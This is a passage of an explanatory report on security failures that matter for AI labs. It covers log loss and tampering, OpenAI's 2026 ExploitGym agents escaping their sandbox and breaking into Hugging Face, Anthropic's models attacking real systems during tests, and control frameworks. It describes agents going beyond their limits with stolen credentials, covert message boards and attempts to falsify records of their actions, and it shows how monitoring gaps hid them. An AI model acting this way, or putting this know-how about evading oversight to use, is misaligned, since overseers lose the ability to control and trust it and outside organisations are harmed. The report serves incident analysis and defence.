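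Wiz wrote that DeepSeek's database allowed "full control over database operations", which would normally include changing and deleting records. Write access is therefore likely, but it is unproven because Wiz did not test it. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what the database held, and the dangers it described in detail involved reading chats, passwords and files. If strangers did have write access, DeepSeek could have ruled out tampering only by comparing the log with a protected copy or by checking a separate record of all activity in the database.

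Tampering can also affect models trained on the altered records. Greg Pollock of UpGuard told Axios that someone who finds an open database like Veritone's could change the training data in it. Similarly, if an AI lab trained a monitor on altered transcripts, the monitor might learn to ignore behaviour that it should report.

Someone who can turn logging off can hide what they do next without altering existing entries. Companies usually guard against this by recording changes to the logging settings, but that record can fail too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a failure in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August and September 2025, the tool did not record four kinds of administrative change, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as recorded by default. The four included changes to an agent's login requirements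 and to the logging of its conversations. A company that found conversation logging switched off might have had no record of who switched it off or when.

Microsoft rated the problem as important, and by mid-October Datadog Security Labs confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the log. A month later, two of them were missing again. In March 2026 those two still appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog did not report that anyone had exploited the gap, but victims would have had trouble noticing.

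### How Microsoft lost its customers' logs

Between 2 and 19 September 2024, Microsoft failed to collect some of its cloud customers' security logs. Business Insider first reported the failure after seeing Microsoft's notice to customers, which blamed a bug in an "internal monitoring agent", a small program that gathers log entries and sends them to central storage. Some copies of the program had failed to upload entries properly.

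Heimdal Security reports that the bug surfaced while Microsoft was fixing a different one in its log collection service. According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and began periodically restarting the program or its server to resume log collection, but the losses continued for another two weeks. Customers were unlikely to notice because the fault affected only log collection and their services kept running normally.

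The affected products included Entra, which manages logins, and Sentinel, which raises security alerts. A customer could therefore have lost both the record of a suspicious login and the alert about it. Microsoft vice-president John Sheehan told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had reversed a change to the service and informed all affected customers. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont disagreed, saying he knew of two customers who had lost data and heard nothing from Microsoft.

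No setting was wrong, so the fault was not a misconfiguration, and it wasn't the usual kind of security flaw because it let nobody in. Microsoft said it was unrelated to any security compromise. But a customer investigating an intrusion from those weeks would have faced the same gaps as one who had never switched logging on. An AI lab that had configured everything correctly could lose oversight data in the same way, because a monitor can't use a transcript until some program has delivered it.

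### Logs that customers had not paid for

In 2023, many victims of an attack on Microsoft's email service lacked a crucial log because it came only with a more expensive licence. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents. The Board found that a group linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create its own login tokens. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

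The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had bought the premium licence, which included a log of who opened which emails. It had also written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual access in that log. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have passed for normal, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, so the log alone would not have been enough.

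Few if any of the other victims had bought the log. Microsoft turned it on for them once it knew about the attack, but it had not collected the earlier records. The Commerce Department had to rely on partial records from Microsoft, which first reported that the group had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed access from 6 June. British victims also lacked the log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

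Microsoft was also missing records. It dated the first access to 15 May, about a month before the State Department's call, but the Board heard that the attack might have begun earlier, since logs were usually kept for only 30 days. An intrusion may therefore appear to start where the surviving records begin, even if it started earlier.

Microsoft also had no logs to show how or when the group had stolen the key. Its staff worked through 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation, that the key had been in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. An AI lab that lost a checkpoint and had no record of who had read it could likewise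 be left with several plausible explanations and no way to know whether it had closed the route the thief used.

The Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs. It also wanted a minimum standard under which any access to a customer's business data, including by the provider, would create a record the customer could see. Providers would keep these records for at least six months by default.

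In 2023, after strong criticism of its response to the attack, Microsoft began giving customers free access to more logs, which it had previously sold as an extra. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it also extended how long it kept some of them that October. These changes could not help with the log entries that Microsoft's collection program failed to deliver a year later.

### Why missing records raise no alarm

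An alert normally depends on a record. The State Department's rule, for example, looked for unusual entries in the email log, so it could never have fired without that log. When records stop arriving, an alert system produces no alerts, just as it would on a day without unusual activity. If staff judge a system's safety by its number of alerts, lost records make the system look safer.

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor flags 1 percent of the transcripts (invented figures). Staff will see about 100 alerts on a normal day, typically give or take about 10 by chance. If the collection program loses 5 percent of the transcripts at random, staff will see about 95 alerts, which is within the normal range even though 500 tasks went unchecked.

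Log losses may not be random. A collection program might fail mostly on very long transcripts, which could come from the tasks where agents have the most opportunity to misbehave. If the missing 5 percent of logs would have produced half of the alerts, staff would see only 50 of every 100. They would probably notice the drop, but they might credit it to a recent improvement in the model.

Comparing two independent counts would expose the problem in both cases. If the system that starts the tasks counts 10,000 and the log store receives 9,500 transcripts, 500 are missing. This works only if the first count is complete. A lab may never have connected some of its agents to the monitor, and outside testers found such gaps at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

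### Defences for logs and their limits

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, with partners including the US agencies CISA and the FBI, has published a baseline for event logging that covers protecting logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Blumira, a security company that summarised the advice, explains that intruders often alter or delete a compromised machine's logs to delay discovery. Organisations should therefore copy their logs to a central store and restrict deletion to people who need it.

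The central store should be in a separate cloud account, so that an intruder who takes over the main account can't also alter its logs. For an AI lab, this would also stop an agent from editing the record of its own actions, as long as the agent's service account can add entries but not change them. The separation gives little protection if the same administrator's login opens both accounts. However, central storage puts many records behind one set of permissions. DeepSeek's open database combined entries from several internal services, so one missing password exposed them all.

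Write-once storage goes further by preventing anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a record until a set date. It protects accurate records from later tampering, but it also preserves false or incomplete ones, and it doesn't stop anyone from reading them. If an agent prints a password into a transcript, the lab can't remove it from the protected copy and has to cancel the password instead. The lab can't cancel a user's home address, so it needs to filter out private details before it stores the transcript, although filters, like leak scanners, miss some of them.

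Retention rules have to balance the risk of deleting records that an investigation will need against the risk that records kept for years will leak. For systems that hold signing keys, the Board recommended keeping access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. The stolen Microsoft key dated from 2016 and worked until June 2023, so the company would have had to keep those logs from 2016 to at least June 2025. The Board thought ten years or more might be appropriate for some especially valuable logs.

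The six months the Board proposed for ordinary access logs would cover a typical espionage case, since Google Cloud's median for such intrusions in 2025 was 122 days. It would be too short for the years-long intrusions that RAND describes. A lab could reasonably keep different records for different periods. A log of who opened which checkpoint takes up little space and contains few secrets, so there is little reason to delete it. Full transcripts are much riskier to keep, but investigators would need them if a lab learned that a model had been misbehaving for a year, so deleting them after a month would be a poor compromise.

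After the attack on its email service, Microsoft adopted a two-year retention period for the audit logs of its identity systems, which it announced in its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). That same month, its log-collection software was losing customers' records before they were stored, which a retention period cannot prevent.

An alert that fires when a log stream stops can catch some of these losses. It works best for a busy stream, where even a few minutes without entries is suspicious. For a log that receives one entry a week, a company would have to wait much longer to tell a fault from a lack of activity. Partial losses are harder to catch because some entries keep arriving. Microsoft described its missing data as "partially incomplete", so an alert for a complete stop might never have fired. Comparing the number of records received with the number expected would be more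 reliable, at least where a second system can supply the expected number.

Companies can also test a log by doing something that should appear in it. Datadog Security Labs found the gaps in Microsoft's agent-building tool this way, by changing an agent's settings and waiting a day for the records to arrive. It discovered the second failure only because it repeated the test after Microsoft had fixed the first. An AI lab could test its monitor by regularly running a harmless task that should trigger an alert. If no alert came, staff would know something had failed between the agent and the monitor, though they would still have to find out which earlier transcripts were missing.

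## What part did ordinary faults play when AI agents escaped testing in 2026?

OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 through previously unknown software flaws, but ordinary faults helped them break into Hugging Face and spread there. The most important were user tokens already on the internet and service accounts with too many permissions. Anthropic's models got online that year through an ordinary fault, a misconfiguration that had left a partner's test machines connected to the internet.

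Neither company has reported losing model weights. But OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's research infrastructure weeks after its staff had seen signs of trouble.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to find out the most the models could do.

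Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. Agents sometimes needed extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package store that OpenAI ran on its own machines using Artifactory, software made by JFrog. Many agents used the same store, often with the same credential, and the store could reach the internet.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Broken test questions aren't security faults, but they gave very persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

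### From the first notes to the break-in

The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an unintended message board. The agents used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't need a software flaw. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access at about the same time.

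On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store through another unknown flaw. A security tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call let the test continue. The agents' heavy use brought the store down on 4 July, and staff investigating the outage found the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaw and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

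Within about a day, agents used different flaws in the rebuilt store to get back on the internet, and they soon set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts.

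On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, which lasted until 13 July. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they suspected that the program would check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built in that check.

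Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over more of OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials after the intrusion, so the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

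### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process uploaded datasets and took full control of at least one of the machines those workers ran on. They gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster, which is a group of machines managed together. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. The private data they copied included a 731-megabyte file belonging to a different cybersecurity test.

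One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean, so there is no sign that the intrusion spread to their users.

Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents compromised systems inside OpenAI. On 19 July they took control of a machine that ran the package store and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They read 956 entries in a service that stores passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the test infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says that these actions contributed nothing to the Hugging Face attack and that the incident did not affect customer data or products.

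In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. The company blocked ExploitGym from running, rebuilt the compromised cluster and removed the package store from the research environment.

### What OpenAI says about the weights

OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents reached any model weights, or whether any of the 956 passwords and keys would have opened the storage that held them. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, presumably by encrypting them with new keys.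 In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

A careful company would change the keys if the old ones might have leaked, but it would also change them to stop anyone from running a model that had just broken into another company. The rekeying therefore isn't evidence that agents reached the weights. OpenAI's silence about whether they could have is harder to interpret. A statement that the weights had been out of reach would have reassured customers and governments, and OpenAI made similar statements about customer data. But it may have avoided the subject because any detail about which credentials open which storage would help the next intruder.

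On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The company evidently lacked a complete list of the checkpoints in use. That is a serious gap in protecting its weights, because staff can't lock or rekey a copy they have forgotten.

### The zero-days

OpenAI and Hugging Face report zero-days in JFrog's package store and in Hugging Face's own software for processing datasets. Several flaws in JFrog's store let agents reach the internet, become administrators, swap trusted software for their own and run code inside the store. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight separate flaws. Hugging Face's software ran code that agents had hidden in a dataset.

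Hugging Face's flaws fit the definition of a zero-day because the company didn't know about them, but they weren't exotic. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could have found them too.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI hasn't explained how, so the event can't be placed on either list. The cause could have been a wrong setting, a known flaw or another zero-day.

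### The ordinary faults

| Ordinary fault | Where | What it did for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One credential shared by many test runs | OpenAI | Gave access to the May message board and helped in the June takeover; OpenAI withdrew it before the July escape |
| User tokens already public | Hugging Face's users | Probably necessary for the break-in |
| Service accounts with too many permissions | Hugging Face, and probably OpenAI | Probably necessary for the spread between systems |
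| An application that required no login | A customer of the cloud company Modal | Made the attack easier to run |
| Stored key material readable without a login | OpenAI | Saved time in regaining administrator rights on 19 July |
| A known, unpatched flaw in Linux | OpenAI | Gave control of one machine on 19 July, with no part in the Hugging Face attack |

Only three of the six are misconfigurations in the strict sense: the wide permissions, the application without a login and the readable keys. The public tokens were leaked credentials, the Linux problem was a software flaw, and OpenAI had shared the store credential on purpose.

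### Which ordinary faults were necessary

According to OpenAI, no ordinary fault would have been enough for the agents to escape in July. They escaped even though the company had already withdrawn the shared credential. But the credential may have had a lasting effect, because withdrawing it doesn't remove what a model learned while it had access. The research model did part of its training while the first message board was running, and OpenAI found that its agents had learned in training to improvise ways of communicating.

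In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) puts more blame on the design of the test environment. OpenAI isolated the agents but gave all of them access to one shared service that was connected to the network, which Horatau calls a classic failure of isolation. The criticism seems right, because a flaw in a package store with no route to the internet would have given the agents no way out. OpenAI's decision to remove the store also supports it. But the access wasn't a misconfiguration, because OpenAI had intended it. A tool that checks for settings the owner didn't intend would have found nothing wrong.

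The public tokens were probably necessary for the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had to upload a dataset to attack its dataset software, and uploading requires an account. Wijk and colleagues report that agents tried to create accounts, and that OpenAI had seen no successful attempt. An agent might have managed to create one a day later, so the tokens may only have made the attack happen sooner. Lasso had found the same kind of fault, publicly exposed tokens, in 2023.

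The permissions on the credentials that agents obtained strongly affected how far they got into Hugging Face's systems. An agent running GPT-5.6 got into a worker through the same flaw as the research model and obtained temporary credentials for the machine. These let it read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. Agents running the research model found credentials with much broader rights. One was a shared credential with full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. These agents went from running code in a single worker to having high-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

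SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes most of the spread to exposed service credentials, and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. Narrower permissions would very likely have kept the intrusion smaller but might not have contained it completely, because agents that had found several unknown flaws in a few weeks could have found another.

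The other ordinary faults mostly saved the agents time. A Modal customer had left an application open without a login, and agents used it as a base for the attack. They already had internet access through the package store, so they could probably have managed without the application, but with more difficulty. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

Readable keys also helped agents inside OpenAI. Agents had stolen the store's signing key on 13 July and left a copy where anyone on the network could read it. Six days later, agents running a different research model found the copy and used it to become administrators again. The key still worked because nobody at OpenAI knew it had leaked. Without the copy, the agents could perhaps have repeated the original theft, because OpenAI didn't block the flaw behind it until 20 July.

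The Linux flaw and a method of attacking it were already public. OpenAI calls the flaw recent but doesn't say how long a fix had been available, so it is impossible to tell whether the company was slow to install it. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the 956 passwords and keys more than an hour before they used the flaw to take over the machine, so installing the fix would probably not have protected those credentials.

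### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to intervene two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

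The agents' task was to hack, so an alert about hacking was easy to mistake for expected behavior. Almost any alert from such a test would look harmless for the same reason, so a company needs to decide beforehand which actions are out of bounds. Microsoft's handling of its sharing link involved a similar mistake. A scan detected the link, but the finding was then wrongly marked as a false positive.

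Stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the escape. OpenAI investigated on 5 July, fixed what it found and restarted its cyber tests, and the agents were online again almost immediately. But the managers responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. If the June findings had reached them, they might have repaired the store and also asked why isolated agents were cooperating.

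Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to Tech Trenches, its AI-based detection system connected the signs of an attack but didn't alert the team on call. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### What OpenAI's monitors could see

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning traces, but it had focused the monitoring mainly on staff use of coding agents and gave less attention to research workloads such as ExploitGym. The agents often wrote openly about cheating and attacking other systems. OpenAI had the most useful evidence in its own records but no system for acting on it in time.

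OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The agents began their new message board on the afternoon of 8 July and first got internal data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, so there would have been about two and a half days in which to raise the alarm. The claim is plausible given how explicit the agents' reasoning was. But OpenAI made it when it already knew what the attack looked like, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitors produce. The June alert also shows that warning the security team doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the test.

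Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true if the investigators' transcripts differed from those logs, or if OpenAI missed the attempts that succeeded. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't address its claim.

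The stolen sensor credentials also matter for the logs, because agents that can get a monitoring system's credentials may be able to stop it from recording what they do. OpenAI reports no interference with its monitoring tool, and the tool's alert on 19 July worked. Even so, a lab should keep monitoring credentials out of any store that its test machines can reach.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI assumed in its new design that agents will find more unknown flaws. High-risk tests must now run inside virtual machines, and two independent sets of network controls limit what each test can reach. OpenAI has prohibited these tests from reaching the live internet, directly or through another service. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services they still need, which addresses Horatau's criticism.

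OpenAI is also using its own models to search for wrong settings and weak software, and it plans to run these checks continuously because routine changes keep introducing new gaps. It warns that agents can find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise sound system, which affects how far the general breach record applies to AI labs. It is also adding detectors for unusually large outgoing transfers, which could help catch the theft of a checkpoint.

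OpenAI has extended its monitoring of reasoning traces to training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The biggest change to monitoring is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test.

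Much of this was unfinished in August. OpenAI was still building tools to stop a particular kind of test across the whole company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. Its plan has no separate measures for stored checkpoints beyond those it had already taken for the research model's family. Limits on the research network should make weights harder to steal, but they don't control which people and programs can open the files.

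Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, to reduce cheating and teach them to respect limits. A simpler change may provide some of the same benefit. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and their tendency to attack nearby infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The ExploitGym runs had used much lighter instructions.

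### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. Even an event this rare becomes likely when a company runs this many tests.

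All six runs took place in, or in contact with, a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. According to Claude's instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the misconfiguration until the review.

The models therefore had no barrier to break, and the systems they attacked had ordinary weaknesses too. Anthropic lists weak passwords and services that required no login, and says that Claude exploited no complex flaws. The models differed mainly in how they behaved when they saw signs that their targets were real:

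| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred database records at a company with the same name as the fictional target | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

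Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three incidents, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for any of the wrong settings at OpenAI. Model behavior also contributed to the harm, because a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done less damage.

On 30 July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (giving the models the right aims and limits). A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were online, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

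A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supports the broader explanation. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online without needing a misconfiguration.

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April, but the company didn't find them until 24 July. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Because the transcripts were still available, Anthropic could work out months later what had happened. If it had deleted them after a month, it might never have discovered the April incident.

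The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well Anthropic protects weights. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in early April, before it knew about the incidents. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. After the July incidents, it began requiring evaluators to confirm before each test that the sandbox is closed. It also built a monitor that can block an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs.

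Anthropic's review of its internal tests found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Several separate misconfigurations had affected the company's oversight data by causing models to be trained on their own reasoning traces in a fraction of training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model trained that way may start to hide what it is really doing. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to rebuild the system responsible. The faults may have made the models' reasoning a less reliable guide to their behaviour, though they hadn't exposed or deleted any records.

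## Do standard security controls prevent these errors?

Standard security frameworks already cover the most common of these errors, but many companies adopt a framework without applying all of it. A widely used benchmark calls for replacing AWS access keys every 90 days, yet Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 30 percent of AWS users with an active key had one that was more than three years old. Safer default settings seem to help more, though their measured effect ranges from almost nothing at Amazon to cutting public storage in half at Microsoft.

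### From a goal to a setting

A control is a measure, such as requiring a password, that reduces a risk. A control framework is an organised list of controls. Some frameworks set broad goals for any organisation, while others give exact settings for one product.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is among the broadest security standards. Version 2.0, released in 2024, lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that permissions follow least privilege. That goal makes sense for both a hospital and an AI lab, but each has to work out which accounts may read which files. US federal agencies must use the framework, but it is voluntary for private companies, which assess themselves because NIST issues no certificates.

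Revision 5 of NIST's SP 800-53 lists more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. They are more specific, but many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, the control on passwords and keys requires an organisation to replace them after a period it chooses, so a private company could choose five years and still meet the wording.

The CIS Benchmarks fill in such blanks. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, publishes a separate benchmark for each of many products and revises it as the product changes. The 90-day limit comes from its AWS benchmark. Software can check a key's age against that limit without human judgement.

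Companies usually use ISO 27001 and SOC 2 to show customers that an outsider has checked their security. ISO 27001, last revised in 2022, is a standard for managing information security. Its annex has 93 controls, and a company can leave some out if it justifies the choice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits every year. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls a company has described. A type 1 report covers a single date, while a type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over several months.

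Auditors of both kinds read policies, interview staff and examine samples. Suppose a company has 1,000 storage buckets, one of them public by mistake, and an auditor picks 25 at random. The sample has a 2.5 percent chance of including the public one. If it doesn't, the auditor could correctly report that the company has a rule against public buckets and that all 25 followed it.

### Three faults in the frameworks

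SP 800-53 has controls that match public buckets, databases without a login and long-lived keys, and each control has a version that software can check.

| Fault | Control in SP 800-53 | Checkable version | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bucket | Least privilege (AC-6) and review of publicly accessible content (AC-22) | The block on public access is on | Software reads the setting for every bucket |
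| Database without a login | Identification and authentication of users (IA-2) | The database refuses anyone who has not logged in | Software reads the database's settings |
| Long-lived key | Management of passwords and keys (IA-5) | No key is more than 90 days old | Software reads each key's creation date |

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 cover all three under broader headings such as access control. An auditor typically asks for the company's own rule and evidence that staff follow it, so the result depends on how strict the rule is. The consultancy Pivot Point Security similarly says that ISO 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework let each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

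These checks would have caught some of the known errors at AI companies. The second check would have caught the error in DeepSeek's log database if anyone had run it. But Microsoft's sharing link would have passed the first check because the storage account still appeared private. Anthropic's website drafts were in a publishing program, which a benchmark for cloud storage doesn't cover.

### Frameworks written for AI

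NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, each of which selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adds detail to them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned overlays, including one for AI developers, and lists model weights and configuration settings among the things to protect. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

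The project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no finished overlay. The outline is for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify, so it is of limited use to a lab guarding a large language model. The overlays are meant to complement the draft Cyber AI Profile, which Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes.

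The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in 2026, with 247 control objectives in 18 areas. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) says the accompanying audit and assessment materials matter as much as the longer list, because they help a company move from planning to checking.

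The alliance is also writing an annex on catastrophic risks from AI. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reports that the alliance planned to turn risk scenarios into auditable controls by September 2026 and to develop ways of validating them by the end of the year. Pilot assessments should follow in the first half of 2027, and the first entries in a public register should follow in the second half. Nobody can use the annex to compare labs yet.

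The NSA, CISA and partner agencies have published two relevant guides. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It advises them to keep model weights in tightly isolated storage and to harden the interfaces that give access to them. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) recommends encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from, so that owners can tell whether anyone has altered their data. Both guides are voluntary, and neither comes with an audit.

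The AI frameworks make a company less likely to overlook its weights when it lists what to protect, but they add little guidance on the three faults. To fix a public bucket, a lab following any of these frameworks would change the same setting as a shop or a bank. RAND's benchmarks for AI labs are more demanding.

### Capital One, 2019

Capital One was one of the first large banks to move its systems to the cloud, and it had the rules, money and staff needed to apply a control framework. But in March 2019 an outsider copied data on about 106 million people from the bank's AWS storage. A misconfigured firewall let the outsider obtain the credentials of an account that had far more access than it needed. The bank had encrypted its data, but said the unauthorised access also allowed the intruder to decrypt it. Encryption would likewise not protect a model checkpoint from someone using an account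 that is allowed to decrypt it.

In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues compared the attack with version 1.1 of NIST's framework, which the bank appeared to use. They divided the attack into seven steps and matched each step to the framework's goals, making 61 matches to 20 different goals. They concluded that the framework would probably have been sufficient if the bank had applied it properly. The bank managed its credentials, as one goal requires, but neglected the related goal of least privilege.

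That conclusion is fair about least privilege but overstates the value of the framework as a whole. Neto and colleagues matched one of the 20 goals, monitoring for unauthorised people, connections, devices and software, to all seven steps, but a goal that broad would match almost any intrusion. After an attack, it is easy to find a control that should have stopped it, but it is much harder to know beforehand which of a hundred goals the company is failing to meet.

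The bank's logs recorded the malicious access, but no alert led staff to act on it. The bank learned of the theft from an outsider's email on 17 July, almost four months after the intrusion began. It had also helped to develop a tool for monitoring compliance across its cloud accounts, so it had the means to check them continuously. Neto and colleagues cite press reports that the bank bought intrusion-detection software in late 2017 and had not finished installing it more than a year later.

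Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), blamed management as well as technology. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) describes a failure to set up effective risk assessment before the move to the cloud, which began around 2015, although a Capital One executive had said publicly that the bank built a risk framework before it moved anything. The OCC also found that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board did not do enough about some of the concerns the auditors raised. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

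The audits were not thorough enough to find some weaknesses, and the board did not act on others that they did find. More frequent audits might have found the missed weaknesses, but they would not have made the board act on the rest.

The OCC also fined the bank $80 million (OCC, 2020), roughly one day of its 2018 revenue. Complying with the consent order probably took management more effort than paying the fine, since the order required action plans, quarterly progress reports and a tested inventory of the bank's cloud controls. The OCC later released the bank from the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

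### Snowflake's customers, 2024

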